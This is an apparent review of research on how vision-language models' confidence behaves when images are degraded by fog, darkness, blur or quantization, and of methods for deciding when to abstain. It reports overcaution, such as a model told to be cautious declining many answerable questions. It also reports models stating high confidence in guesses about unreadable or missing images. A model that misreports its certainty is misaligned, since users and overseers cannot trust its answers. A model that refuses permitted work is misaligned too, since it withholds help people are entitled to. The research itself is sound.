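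The high AUROC values are based on very few errors. Qwen2-VL made one mistake on the clean photographs, so its AUROC of 0.92 there means only that it had lower confidence in that answer than in 92% of the right ones. The reported accuracies imply about 78 errors in severe low light and 65 in the other 18 conditions combined. More than half of the model's errors therefore came in the one condition where its internal confidence hardly differed between right and wrong answers.

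The prompt may partly explain why the stated confidence stayed flat, as Ferdous acknowledges. Ferdous tried three prompts on five photographs and kept the only one that produced readable replies from Qwen2-VL. That prompt included a worked example with a confidence of 85, and a model that mostly imitates its example will give a similar number for any image.

The follow-up's higher score suggests that the first study also counted some correct replies about the darkest photographs as wrong. If so, the AUROC of 0.62 is too low as well. SmolVLM provides a check because its prompt asked only for an answer, without a number. In severe low light, its accuracy fell from 97% to 42%, but its internal confidence fell only from 0.94 to 0.84, and its AUROC was 0.54. So the failure in low light is probably real, although its size in Qwen2-VL is uncertain.

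### Size and compression

In a follow-up, Ferdous tested whether a larger model would do better. Small devices often run quantized models, which store each weight in fewer bits to save memory. Ferdous compared three versions of Qwen2-VL that fit on the same 16 GB graphics card, again in 19 conditions, for 5,700 predictions in total.

| | 2 billion, 16-bit | 2 billion, 4-bit | 7 billion, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
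| Accuracy | 90.4% | 88.8% | 93.5% |
| Replies with a stated confidence | 99% | 64% | 100% |
| AUROC, stated confidence | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| AUROC, internal confidence | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.98 |

Quantization lowered the small model's accuracy by less than two points but made its internal confidence considerably less reliable. A developer who checked only accuracy would miss this. The larger model had the most reliable internal confidence, even in 4-bit form, but its stated confidence remained a weak guide to errors.

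Ferdous then set a threshold on internal confidence so that each model answered 90% of the clean photographs, and applied it unchanged to the degraded ones. In severe low light, the 7-billion model answered 39 of the 100 photographs and got all 39 right. The 4-bit 2-billion model answered 48 and got 6 wrong, and under severe glare it answered 65 and got 12 wrong. The larger model's internal confidence therefore fell enough in low light to be useful. However, the model would have got 80 of those photographs right without the threshold, so about 41 correct answers were withheld. Zero errors in 39 answers is also compatible with a true error rate of up to about 7%.

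A larger model's internal confidence isn't always useful, though. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* tested a 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from the next generation of the same family, on 2,000 open questions about clean photographs. The model's average internal confidence was 0.999 and its accuracy was 55.6%, for an ECE of 0.443. Very short answers may partly explain this, because a model tuned to follow instructions often puts nearly all its probability on one word. The task may matter as much as the model, since the food questions offered four options and this test offered none. ECE also doesn't measure whether tiny differences in confidence near 0.999 still rank right answers above wrong ones.

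The same study blurred 100 images that Qwen2.5-VL-7B and the much smaller SmolVLM2-500M had both answered correctly, and each model then got three wrong. It measured only accuracy on the blurred images, so it doesn't show whether confidence also fell.

### Fog measured in metres

Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, replaced severity levels with visibility in metres. In the scattering model for fog, the share $t$ of an object's light that gets through depends on its distance $z$ and the density $\beta$ of the fog:

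$$t=e^{-\beta z},\qquad V=\frac{3.912}{\beta}$$

where $V$ is the visibility, the distance at which the contrast of a black object falls to 2%. The constant follows from this threshold, because $-\ln 0.02=3.912$.

The median distance in the photographs is 13.8 metres. At a visibility of 62.5 metres, $\beta$ is 0.0626 per metre, so $t=e^{-0.86}$ and about 42% of the light from an object at that distance gets through. At a visibility of 15.6 metres, $\beta$ is 0.25 and only about 3% gets through. Each halving of the visibility squares the transmission, so at 7.8 metres it is 0.1%. This is less than one of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file, so rounding erases most of it. Three halvings of the visibility can therefore turn a readable image into an empty one.

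Fauzan and Surya applied this fog to 1,000 everyday photographs that contain vehicles or outdoor objects, using another network to estimate the distance of every pixel. They lowered the visibility in eight steps from 250 metres to 1.95 metres. After adding the fog, they drew a red box around one object and asked which of four things it was. They selected the three incorrect options so that always picking the most common object would score only 29%.

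Fauzan and Surya gave the test to five open models with 2 to 5 billion parameters. For each question, they recorded the model's answer, its internal confidence (the largest of the four rescaled option probabilities) and its stated confidence. They then repeated the question with a fifth option that allowed the model to decline, in two wordings. The table shows the results for Qwen3-VL-2B.

| Visibility | Accuracy | Internal confidence | Stated confidence | Chose "too unclear to decide" | Chose "I don't know" |
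|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fog | 99% | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1% | 0% |
| 62.5 m | 97% | 0.99 | 0.95 | 8% | 1% |
| 31.3 m | 92% | 0.97 | 0.94 | 18% | 3% |
| 15.6 m | 74% | 0.91 | 0.93 | 44% | 19% |
| 7.8 m | 38% | 0.82 | 0.90 | 85% | 53% |
| 3.9 m | 25% | 0.80 | 0.90 | 94% | 66% |
| 1.95 m | 25% | 0.81 | 0.90 | 93% | 64% |

The accuracy of all five models fell halfway from its level on clear images to chance at similar visibilities, between 12.1 and 15.9 metres. At 1.95 metres, the four models that had been confident on clear images were right 24% to 31% of the time, but their average internal confidence was 0.68 to 0.84 and their average stated confidence was 0.61 to 1.00.

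Fauzan and Surya measure the delay by dividing the visibility at which accuracy has fallen halfway to chance by the visibility at which confidence has. Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy reached its halfway point at 12.1 metres. Its internal confidence had not reached its own halfway point at 1.95 metres, the lowest visibility tested, so the ratio is at least 6.2 (12.1/1.95). The minimum ratio is higher for the other three confident models.

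The ratio of 6.2 depends on the thickest fog tested. Fauzan and Surya also showed the models a plain grey image with a red box, which is what infinitely thick fog would look like, and Qwen3-VL-4B's internal confidence was still 0.84. Testing thicker fog would raise the ratio without revealing anything new about the model. Its internal confidence levels off and would never reach the halfway point, so "lag" understates the problem.

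Internal confidence helped separate right answers from wrong ones while the image still contained useful information. For Qwen3-VL-2B, its AUROC was 0.98 at a visibility of 62.5 metres, 0.89 at 15.6 metres and 0.53 at 1.95 metres. The last value is expected, because no signal can pick out the right answers when all of them are guesses. However, confidence at 1.95 metres was 0.81 when it should have been about 0.25, so a threshold set on clear images would let many errors through. Among images with a visibility of 15.6 metres or less, including an underwater version of the test, Qwen3-VL-2B's answers with an internal confidence of at least 0.9 were right only 45% of the time.

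The fifth model, SmolVLM2-2.2B, behaved differently. Its internal confidence fell from 0.70 on clear images to 0.38 at 1.95 metres, roughly in step with accuracy. But 0.70 was too low for clear images, where the model got 85% right. When SmolVLM2 had the option of answering that the image was too unclear, it did so for 96% of the clear photographs. It never stated its confidence in a readable form.

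Qwen3-VL-4B was also unusual because its stated confidence fell from 0.95 to 0.61, further than its internal confidence did. In Ferdous's studies, internal confidence was the better signal. Fauzan and Surya point out that the models, images and measures all differ, so neither kind of confidence is safer in general.

### How the question changes the result

Four models rarely declined on clear images, and their use of the option "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide" tracked their loss of accuracy well. At 7.8 metres they chose it 85% to 97% of the time. The wording mattered most for Qwen3-VL-2B, whose rate fell from 85% to 53% when the option was "I don't know". Gemma-4-E2B's rate barely changed (92% and 91%). In the underwater test, Qwen3-VL-2B never chose "I don't know" for more than 30% of the images, even when its answers were no better than guesses.

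Changing the request for a confidence number helped much less. On 300 of the photographs, Fauzan and Surya added an instruction to give a low number if the image was too unclear to be sure. At 1.95 metres, Qwen3-VL-2B then gave an average confidence of 0.96, higher than with the original wording, but got 22% right. When given the option to decline, it chose "too unclear" for 93% of the images in equally thick fog. The stated number evidently did not reflect some information about the bad image that was available to the model.

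The option to decline also failed when the question changed. The four models were asked whether the object in the box was, for example, a car, and could answer "Yes", "No" or "I cannot tell". They chose "I cannot tell" for at most 10% of the images at 7.8 metres. In the thickest fog they answered "No" to almost everything, three of them with an internal confidence of 1.00 and the fourth with 0.92. A driver-assistance or inspection system that used models like these to check whether an object is present could thus get a confident "no" from an image in which nothing is visible.

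### Why ordinary fog tests miss the failure

ImageNet-C's fog, the usual test, is much too light to make these models fail. Fauzan and Surya matched its five severities to median visibilities of 110, 82, 67, 65 and 55 metres by comparing how much contrast it leaves with how much their own fog leaves. Even the strongest severity left every model's accuracy within 5 points of its value on clean images. Someone testing these models on ImageNet-C fog would therefore conclude that they handle fog well and that their high confidence is justified.

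The conversion to visibility is approximate. ImageNet-C adds haze without accounting for distance, so the equivalent visibility varies between photographs by a factor of six to eight. Fauzan and Surya also replaced the measure they had chosen in advance after its results did not decrease with severity. The accuracies directly show that ImageNet-C stays outside the failure range, so that conclusion depends little on the conversion.

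The visibilities in metres also need caution, and they do not give a safe visibility for a real camera. If the network that estimated distances placed everything 20% too far away, all the visibilities would be 20% too high, though the ratio of 6.2 would stay the same. The fog is uniform and does not reduce sharpness, the models received images of at most 448 by 448 pixels, and nobody measured how well people do on the same pictures.

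### Models that reason with images

Xuan and colleagues tested larger models on more kinds of questions, but they did not degrade the images. Their main comparison includes ten commercial and open models. Two of these, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, use the image itself in their chain of reasoning, while others reason only in text or have no special training for reasoning. The table shows some results on MMMU-Pro, the benchmark of knowledge-heavy questions.

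| Model | Type of reasoning | Accuracy | ECE, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | With images | 73.7% | 0.047 |
| o4-mini | With images | 68.7% | 0.174 |
| o1 | In text | 70.4% | 0.245 |
| GPT-4.1 | None | 65.0% | 0.321 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | None | 53.8% | 0.392 |

Higher accuracy doesn't fully explain the better calibration, since o1 was slightly more accurate than o4-mini but had a larger calibration error. The advantage also varied by benchmark. On MathVista, a set of visual mathematics questions, o4-mini's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.388 and o1's was 0.474, so both were badly overconfident.

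Xuan and colleagues also gave models the same problems as pictures and as text. Qwen2.5-VL-72B had an ECE of 0.431 with pictures and 0.200 with text, and GPT-4.1 had 0.216 and 0.131. o3 was better calibrated with pictures, at 0.037 against 0.081 with text. This suggests that much of the overconfidence in ordinary models comes from how they handle visual input, and that training can reduce it. But both models that reason with images come from one company, which has not published how it trained them. Good calibration on sharp diagrams also doesn't show that confidence would fall if the diagrams were blurred.

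### How far this applies to the models of late 2026

Results from small open models are a poor guide to where newer commercial models fail. In *Seeing vs. Counting* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash copied 167 of 170 clean diagrams without error, and the same number under the heavier of two blurs. JPEG compression at quality 30 reduced this to 153. Kang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Modality Fault Lines* that heavy visual noise lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's score by 10.6 points on questions that combined pictures, sound and text, while heavy defocus blur lowered it by less than one point. Tests of these models' confidence therefore need degradations strong enough to make them fail.

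Kim and Moon (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, tested whether models can predict how much accuracy they lose on degraded images. They showed each model three example questions with images at one level of degradation and asked how many of 100 such questions it would get right. Of 25 open models, 24 predicted that blur would lower their accuracy. But 23 predicted too large a drop, often to zero, although their accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell only to chance. This is the opposite of the overconfidence in the fog study. It is consistent with the effect of the "too unclear" option in that study, which also showed that small models can respond to a bad image when the prompt draws attention to it.

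Two commercial models made much better predictions than the open models. Kim and Moon compared each prediction with a simple estimate, the average drop of other models. Under blur, compression, noise and partial covering, GPT-6.1 Terra's predictions were off by 2 points more than this estimate, Claude Sonnet 5.5's by 3 points more, and the open models' by an average of 15 points more. So these newer models can predict fairly accurately how much damage a degradation does. But each prediction covers a whole group of questions, so it doesn't show a user which answer to distrust.

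Kim and Moon also checked whether the probabilities that 16 models assigned to their answers reflected each model's own loss of accuracy at lower resolution, beyond the loss that all models share. The correlation was weak, at 0.23 on average, but higher than the 0.13 for the models' forecasts.

The most direct evidence on confidence in individual answers comes from *Know When to Zoom* (2026), which tested what happens when fine detail is lost. It examined questions that a model got wrong when it was given the whole photograph but right when it was given the same photograph cut into tiles. The photograph must have contained the answer, so the model had most likely lost the detail when it processed the full picture. Two Claude models and two Gemini models all replied that they could not tell in about half of these cases. Claude Haiku and Sonnet gave a wrong answer with a stated confidence of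 70 or more in 9% and 5% of the cases, compared with 48% and 43% for Gemini Flash-Lite and Flash. Some of these cases are due to chance, because some answers also changed from right to wrong when the photograph was cut into tiles.

This difference between the two companies' models matters as much as the average, because it means that a flat confidence curve from a small Qwen model doesn't predict how Claude or Gemini will behave. Neither of the two studies of commercial models tracks a model's confidence in its answers step by step as an image degrades and accuracy falls. How often a model attempts an answer is a rough substitute, and it changes little in *RxScribe Bench* (2026), where GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro attempted hard-to-read handwriting only about 11 and 7.5 percentage points less often than clear writing.

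Even for a single model, the format of the question can affect confidence more than the loss of detail does. When *Know When to Zoom* asked the Gemini models to read printed codes that were too small to read, they claimed to have read the code or gave high confidence in at most 14% of cases. Much of the difference from multiple-choice questions is probably because those always offer a plausible guess, while a code has to be exactly right.

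## Why can confidence stay high when the evidence is gone?

Researchers have proposed four reasons why a model still answers when an image is unreadable, and why it assigns that answer a high probability or states high confidence in it as a number. The model may answer from its language prior, its training may have rewarded answers over refusals, it may write high numbers by default, or its internal states may reflect the loss of evidence even though its output does not. Several of these can be true at once.

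### Answers that come from the question

The language prior is easiest to see when the image is missing. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) tested models on 200 questions about pictures, such as what type of fracture an X-ray showed, without providing the pictures. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since replaced. On average, they described details of the nonexistent images without any sign of doubt more than 60% of the time. On a four-option version of MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 got 48% right without the pictures and 76% with them.

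Models may be doing more than guessing when the image is missing. When the prompt told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks that Asadi and colleagues tried. They suspect a model that treats the image as present also draws on hidden patterns in the benchmark. Some questions may also have leaked into the training data, and the usual wording could then trigger a memorised answer.

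A black or blurred frame still fills the prompt with visual tokens, so it poses a slightly different problem from a missing image. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, blurred the images of twelve benchmarks in seven steps, until even the outlines of objects were gone. LLaVA-v1.6-7B gave the same answer at every step for 48.1% of the questions, and two Qwen2.5-VL models did so for 28.7% and 32.2%. When asked what some cows were eating, one of the Qwen models kept answering "hay", although the correct answer was grains. As the blur increased, its explanation moved from what the picture showed to what cows usually eat.

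On RePOPE, a set of yes/no questions about whether an object is present, one model's accuracy fell from 92.7% to 56.8% under the heaviest blur, while the answers it never changed were 93.3% right. An unchanged answer is right exactly when it was right on the clear image, so the 93.3% is not evidence of skill on blurred images. Some unchanged answers may still have been justified, because heavy blur leaves large areas of colour intact.

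A language prior can explain which answer a model gives, but not why the model is highly confident in it. A model relying on an accurate prior would be only as confident as that prior supports. In the thickest fog Fauzan and Surya tested, four models were far more confident than that, so something other than an accurate prior must have produced their confidence.

### False text next to a blurred image

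Text in the prompt can act much like a prior. In *The Illusion of Grounding*, Basavaraj and Chandel (2026) asked four open models 2,000 questions about everyday photographs and supplied retrieved documents, as a search-based assistant would. One document contained the right answer, and the false ones were copies with the decisive word changed, such as the colour of a bus. The table shows the share of right answers. The values for blur with false documents are approximate because they are inferred from the reported figures.

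| Model | Clear image, correct document | Clear image, 20 false documents added | Heavy blur, correct document | Heavy blur, 20 false documents added | Loss beyond the sum of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 93% | 49% | 97% | 10% | 43 points |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 94% | 37% | 97% | 7% | 33 points |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 94% | 28% | 95% | 5% | 24 points |
| LLaVA-0.5B | 93% | 20% | 95% | 6% | 17 points |

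Blur alone did no harm here because the correct document gave the answer. With blur and false documents together, accuracy fell to about the 4.8% expected from picking one of the 21 documents at random. The excess loss therefore mostly reflects how much the clear photograph had protected each model from the false documents. InternVL3 had the largest excess loss because it had made the most use of the photograph.

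Relying on text when the picture is unreadable is not a mistake in itself. To check whether the models gave each source its due, Basavaraj and Chandel measured how far the image alone and the text alone shifted the odds between the image's answer and the document's claim. They then fitted

$$L_{\text{both}} = w_I\,L_{\text{image}} + w_T\,L_{\text{text}}$$

where each $L$ is a shift in log-odds relative to a blank image with no document. An ideal observer that treats the sources as independent has $w_I=w_T=1$. The ratio $w_T/w_I$ was 1.23 and 1.32 for the two LLaVA models, 0.94 for Qwen2-VL and 0.68 for InternVL3. Relative to the evidence they extracted from each source, then, only the LLaVA models gave text too much weight. All four were poorly calibrated under stress, with an ECE between 0.16 and 0.30, although this figure pools blur, cropping and false text.

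Newer commercial models can be misled by text too. On 500 of the questions, Gemini 3.8 Flash got 96.8% right when given a correct document and 60.2% when the document contradicted the picture. Basavaraj and Chandel did not test Gemini on blurred images.

### Following MedGemma to a black image

In *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, Hao and Floresca (2026) followed individual cases that a model originally got right. Averages over many images cannot show what happens to such cases. They used photographs of the retina graded for diabetic eye disease (APTOS), photographs of skin lesions (HAM10000) and yes/no questions about radiology images (VQA-RAD). Every question offered an option to abstain, and the prompt told the model to choose that option if it could not answer with confidence.

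They first selected the cases that a model got right on the clean image with an entropy below 0.30 over the options. If only two options have any probability, an entropy below 0.30 means that one of them has at least about 91%. They then degraded each image with either noise or blur through 14 levels, the last being a black image, and recorded the option probabilities at every level.

The **evidence boundary** is the first level of image degradation at which the share of confident, correct answers falls to what a model would score by always giving the same answer. That score was 25% for the retinal sample, 18.5% for skin and 50% for radiology. Hao and Floresca caution that the boundary does not prove the evidence has disappeared. They define a **mirage** as any answer other than abstention at this level, even a correct one. An earlier paper, *Mirage Probes* (2026), instead identified mirages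 by comparing a model's responses with and without the image.

Hao and Floresca tried three models, but only MedGemma, a small medical model from Google, had enough usable cases to follow. LLaVA-Med had only 24 because it spread its probability over the options for nearly every image. Ovis had none because it abstained on almost all retinal and radiology questions and spread its probability over the options on the skin images. The results below therefore cover only MedGemma, on 730 cases that it had answered well.

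| Images | Degradation | Boundary level | Still answered (mirage rate) | Wrong | Wrong with entropy below 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | Noise | 4 | 64.8% | 37.9% | 16.8% |
| Retina | Blur | 7 | 16.0% | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| Skin | Noise | 3 | 100% | 63.6% | 9.0% |
| Skin | Blur | 5 | 100% | 65.0% | 17.1% |
| Radiology | Noise | 8 | 84.4% | 17.2% | 6.2% |
| Radiology | Blur | 7 | 86.7% | 19.5% | 8.6% |

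The word "mirage" makes some of these results sound worse than they are. At the boundary, MedGemma still answered 67.2% of the radiology questions correctly, and many of those answers counted as mirages only because the model did not abstain. Its internal confidence had also dropped in many cases, so confident errors made up at most 17.1% of any sample.

Beyond the boundary, confidence could rise again. On blurred skin images, about 26% of wrong answers had low entropy (high confidence) at the boundary, compared with 78.5% across all levels from the boundary to the last one before black. MedGemma's uncertainty was highest while the image was partly readable. By the time the image was black, it diagnosed actinic keratosis, a precancerous skin condition, in all 346 cases. A threshold on internal confidence would therefore miss many of the errors on the worst images.

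MedGemma seemed to behave well on the retinal photographs, abstaining on every black image. But when Hao and Floresca reversed the order of the options, it never abstained on them. On noisy images at or beyond the boundary, 99.1% of its answers were the letter it had chosen most often in the original order. At high noise, that letter had originally meant abstaining, but in the reversed list it meant an eye without diabetic disease. A third ordering gave another pattern, so a preference for one letter does not fully explain the behaviour.

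The radiology results give some support to the language-prior explanation. For each question, Hao and Floresca measured how much the wording alone, without an image, raised the probability of the right answer. Cases with a higher value were more likely to get an answer than an abstention at the boundary (AUROC 0.65 to 0.67). But on 120 clean radiology cases, MedGemma said "No" 65.8% of the time with the answer options in their original order and "Yes" 77.5% of the time with the order reversed. A prior based on medical content would not change with the order of the options, so part of the default comes from the question's layout.

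### Does the model register that the evidence is gone?

Hao and Floresca also trained probes, which are simple classifiers, on MedGemma's internal activations. Using activations from the end of the prompt, the probes predicted whether the model would answer or abstain at the boundary, with an AUROC of 0.895 to 0.994 on the retinal and radiology images. They could not train a probe for the skin images because MedGemma did not abstain on any of them at the boundary.

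Such a probe does not show that the model's activations encode whether the image supports its answer. The probe was trained to predict the model's output, and the activations just before an output must contain whatever produces it. If MedGemma abstains because of where the option appears in the list, a probe can detect that equally well. A better test would use only cases in which the model answers, and check whether a probe can distinguish answers the image supports from those it does not. Researchers would then have to change that internal signal and see whether the answer changes. Hao and Floresca say that their probe does not establish a causal mechanism.

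Changing the prompt gives more direct evidence. In *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) covered the lesion in 200 skin photographs and asked MedGemma-4B for the most likely condition. It still gave a diagnosis for 88% of them, typically basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. When the prompt asked it to describe the visible features before deciding, it abstained on 72% instead of 12%. The same prompt also raised accuracy on one set of intact photographs from 16.7% to 24.8%, which a general reluctance to answer would not explain.

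The 88% partly reflects instruction-following, because the printed prompts ask for the most likely condition from a list and do not offer "cannot tell" as an option. A covered lesion is also more conspicuous than a blurred one.

The improvement could mean that MedGemma had registered the missing lesion all along, or that the request for a description made it process the image differently. Wang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. On intact skin photographs, visual tokens received 2.85% of the model's attention with the direct question and 3.98% with the description. These figures are averages over many layers that attend mainly to nearby tokens, so the low values don't mean that the model ignored the image. A description also puts the lesion's absence into words, which the model can then use when it decides. The experiment therefore shows that MedGemma can often detect the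 missing lesion when asked to describe the image, but not whether it does so when it answers directly.

The fog experiment is ambiguous in the same way, because Qwen3-VL-2B usually chose "too unclear" when that option was available but stated high confidence when it wasn't.

Zhou and colleagues came closer to showing that information inside a model can fail to reach the answer. They used 197 pairs of pictures, each with a normal picture and a version edited to change a familiar count, for example by giving an ostrich a third leg. Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave the right count for 138 of the normal pictures and only 6 of the edited ones. In about half the cases where it wrongly gave the familiar count, a probe on an intermediate layer assigned the true count a probability above 50%.

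They then copied activations from the run with the edited picture into the run with the normal one. Copying from early layers had almost no effect, while copying from late layers moved the answer towards the edited count. But the whole edit multiplied the odds of the true count relative to the familiar one by only about 1.35. These pictures were sharp, so the result shows that a model can underuse evidence that is present, but not whether it represents the absence of evidence.

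### What training contributes

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) argues that standard training gives a model little reason to look at the image when the question already predicts the answer. Training minimises the negative log-probability of the correct answer. Let $A$ be the answer, $Q$ the question and $V$ the image. The most that a model can reduce its average loss by using the image is

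$$H(A\mid Q)-H(A\mid V,Q)=I(A;V\mid Q)$$

which is the information that the image adds once the question is known. Suppose that 95% of the bananas in a training set are yellow and the rest are green. For a question about a banana's colour, looking at the picture reduces the loss by at most 0.20. For four equally likely dishes the figure is $\ln 4\approx1.39$, about seven times as much. Across the ten domains in the paper, at least one of five commercial models answered 46.1% of the questions correctly without the image.

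This argument explains why a model might neglect the image, but not why it would be overconfident. The same loss rewards accurate probabilities, so the best model that ignores the image would give each of the four dishes 25%. Confidence may stay high on a blank image because almost every training image came with a definite answer, and the model remains just as certain on images unlike any it has seen. Later training could add to this if it gives credit only for right answers, because a guess among four options then scores 0.25 on average and an abstention scores zero. Both explanations are plausible, but these studies do not test them.

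Some evidence suggests that training can change how much a model uses the image. Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on pairs of normal and edited pictures, where the same question had a different answer for each picture. Accuracy on the subset they analysed rose from 11.6% to 65.2%. The training data came from the same collection of pictures, so memorisation may explain part of the gain, and the researchers did not measure confidence.

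Another suspect is alignment training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Mireku, Attah-Anyen and colleagues, in *Do Safety-Aligned Vision-Language Models Degrade Differently Under Common Image Corruptions?*, compared four models before and after such training. Under noise, blur, brightness changes and compression, they divided the aligned model's error by that of its base version:

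- 0.64 for Qwen2-VL-2B
- 0.90 for Gemma-3-4B
- 1.10 for InternVL2.5-2B
- 1.19 for a model listed as Gemma-3-7B, a size that Google's Gemma 3 release did not include

A value below 1 means that the aligned model made fewer errors. The results show no consistent effect, but the data were too limited to detect a modest one. Most pairs answered only ten questions per benchmark, and the unaligned Gemma models often failed to follow the question format. The InternVL comparison is the cleanest because both versions had already learned to follow instructions. On one benchmark, the aligned version did better than the base version under light blur and worse under heavy blur. Mireku and colleagues suggest that the aligned version fills in missing detail from its language prior. But the base version's accuracy rose from 20% to 50% as the blur got heavier, which suggests that the reversal was due to chance.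 The researchers measured only accuracy, so their results don't show whether alignment training makes models more confident on bad images.

An instruction to be cautious can make a model decline too many questions. In *When Safety Overrides Vision*, Gupta and Chakraborty (2026) told three open models to abstain whenever an answer was uncertain or not directly visible. Qwen3-VL-8B, which had answered everything before, then declined 28% to 56% of the questions on three benchmarks of ordinary photographs. The image still influenced the model's internal activations when it declined. Gupta and Chakraborty describe this as safety alignment overriding vision, but they changed the instruction, not the training.

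They also argue that the model had the answers even when it abstained. When they suppressed an internal direction linked to refusal, abstention on yes/no questions about objects fell from 56% to 1%. But correct answers rose by 27 points and wrong answers by 30, about what guessing would produce. Either the model did not have many of those answers, or the intervention damaged them.

Training may also explain why a model's stated confidence barely changes. If most confidence statements in its training text are high, a model can learn to end its answers with "90" by default. This fits the near-constant stated confidence of small models and its sensitivity to wording. It also fits Ferdous's comparison of 4-bit Qwen2-VL models, in which internal confidence improved more with size than stated confidence did. But some models' stated confidence does fall with image quality, as Qwen3-VL-4B's did in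 fog. A learned default also cannot explain high internal confidence, which involves no written number.

### Which explanations have been tested

Language priors are the best-supported cause of the answers themselves, because many answers stayed the same when researchers removed or blurred the images. Their role in the high confidence is conjecture. Experiments show that MedGemma and several other small models can often detect an unreadable image when the prompt directs them to the problem. It is unknown whether they also detect it when asked an ordinary question.

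The two explanations based on training are less well tested. The mathematical argument shows that a model can neglect the image with little penalty, but none of these studies varied how often training rewarded abstention and then measured confidence on unreadable images. They also did not change the confidence statements in the training data to see whether the model's stated numbers changed too.

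## When should a model decline to answer, and does it?

Whether a model should decline depends on what a mistake costs. Let a wrong answer cost $C$ and let declining cost $D$, for example the time it takes to get a second photograph or a person's opinion. A right answer costs nothing. If the answer is right with probability $p$, answering costs $(1-p)C$ on average, so answering is cheaper than declining when

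$$(1-p)\,C<D\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p>1-\frac{D}{C}$$

Ortiz credits this kind of rule to a 1970 paper by Chow. If an error is ten times as bad as declining ($C=10$, $D=1$), the model should answer only when $p$ is above 0.9. If an error is a hundred times as bad, the threshold is 0.99.

The rule requires the true probability of being right, but a system has only the model's confidence. Suppose a model reports 0.92 for a photograph taken in the dark, but only a quarter of such answers are right. Since 0.92 is above 0.9, the system answers, with an expected loss of $0.75\times10=7.5$ instead of the 1 for declining. Qwen3-VL-2B came close to this in Fauzan and Surya's thickest fog and murkiest water, where its answers with an internal confidence of at least 0.9 were right only 45% of the time, which would give an expected loss of 5.5 per answer.

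### Choosing a threshold from data

Because confidence is not a true probability, designers usually choose the threshold by experiment. They run the model on held-out questions, which have known answers and were not used in training, and rank its answers from most to least confident. They calculate the coverage and selective risk of accepting only the top answer, then the top two, and so on, and plot risk against coverage to get the risk-coverage curve. They choose the threshold with the lowest average cost, or the one with the highest coverage that keeps the risk under a set limit.

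Ortiz plotted this curve for Gemini 2.0 Flash on 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos. The last column of the table uses the costs from the example above.

| Threshold on stated confidence | Coverage | Selective risk | Average cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 23.6% | 2.35 |
| 0.54 | 97.3% | 22.6% | 2.23 |
| 0.71 | 63.7% | 9.4% | 0.96 |
| 0.83 | 63.0% | 9.0% | 0.94 |
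| 0.92 | 17.3% | 1.9% | 0.86 |

Declining every question would cost 1.00, and at these costs even the best threshold in the table lowers that by only 14%. The designer also has few coverage levels to choose from, because the model gave a confidence of about 0.9 for 137 of the 300 questions, so moving the threshold from 0.90 to 0.92 cuts coverage from 63% to 17%. The 1.9% risk at the strictest threshold comes from one error in 52 answers.

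A better signal could reach the same risk while declining less. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026), a study of text models, gives the smallest share of questions that a method must decline to bring an error rate $\mu$ down to a target $\alpha$:

$$\frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

A method that declines only questions the model would get wrong could lower the error rate on answered questions from 23.6% to 9.4% by declining about 16% of all questions, which is the minimum. Using Gemini's stated confidence to achieve the same reduction meant declining 36%.

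### Why a threshold can fail on worse images

A threshold controls the average error rate only for images like the held-out ones. Suppose that answers given at 0.92 confidence are right 92% of the time on clear photographs and 25% of the time on dark ones. If 3% of these answers come from dark photographs, their overall accuracy falls to 90%, the point where answering stops being worthwhile. If 20% do, it falls to about 79%, even though the model and the threshold are unchanged.

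Conformal prediction gives a list of possible labels instead of one answer, with a formal guarantee of how often the list will contain the right label. The designer uses held-out images to find the cut-off at which the lists contain the right label for 90% of them. For new images from the same source, the lists will also contain the right label at least 90% of the time on average, however poor the model is. If the held-out images were clean, the guarantee does not apply to photographs from a dirty or badly lit camera, because they do not come from the same source.

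Sharma and Dutta (2026), in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, tested such a guarantee on CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP, which match images with labels but do not write text. They set the cut-off on ordinary ImageNet photographs. On sketches of the same kinds of objects, the lists contained the right label only 86% of the time. On a set of photographs that are especially hard for classifiers, the figure was between 65% and 82%, depending on the model. These are averages, and some object classes did much worse. For 10% to 12% of classes, fewer than 70% of the sketches got a list with the right label, and for the worst class none did. Sketches differ from photographs in style rather than quality, but the guarantee fails for the same reason.

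Two remedies partly helped. When the system declined to answer for any sketch whose list had more than five labels, the remaining lists were right 88% to 90% of the time, but it answered for only 47% to 74% of the sketches. Setting the cut-off using the sketches instead gave lists that were right 93% of the time on ordinary photographs. This suggests setting the cut-off using the worst images a system is likely to receive, although the system will then be more cautious than necessary on good ones.

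Thresholds for text models also often fail when the data changes. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, a fixed threshold missed its risk target in 14 of 16 transfers from one dataset to another.

Ortiz's threshold still worked with less evidence, however. When Ortiz cut the videos to 6 frames and kept the threshold at 0.71, coverage fell from 63.7% to 53.7% and risk stayed at about 9%. The threshold withheld more answers and kept the error rate about the same, which is what a designer would want, though Ortiz counts this test as a failure. A threshold of 0.71 would also have rejected Ortiz's own example of overconfidence, a wrong answer about how one dog held another down, given from 6 frames with a confidence of 0.70.

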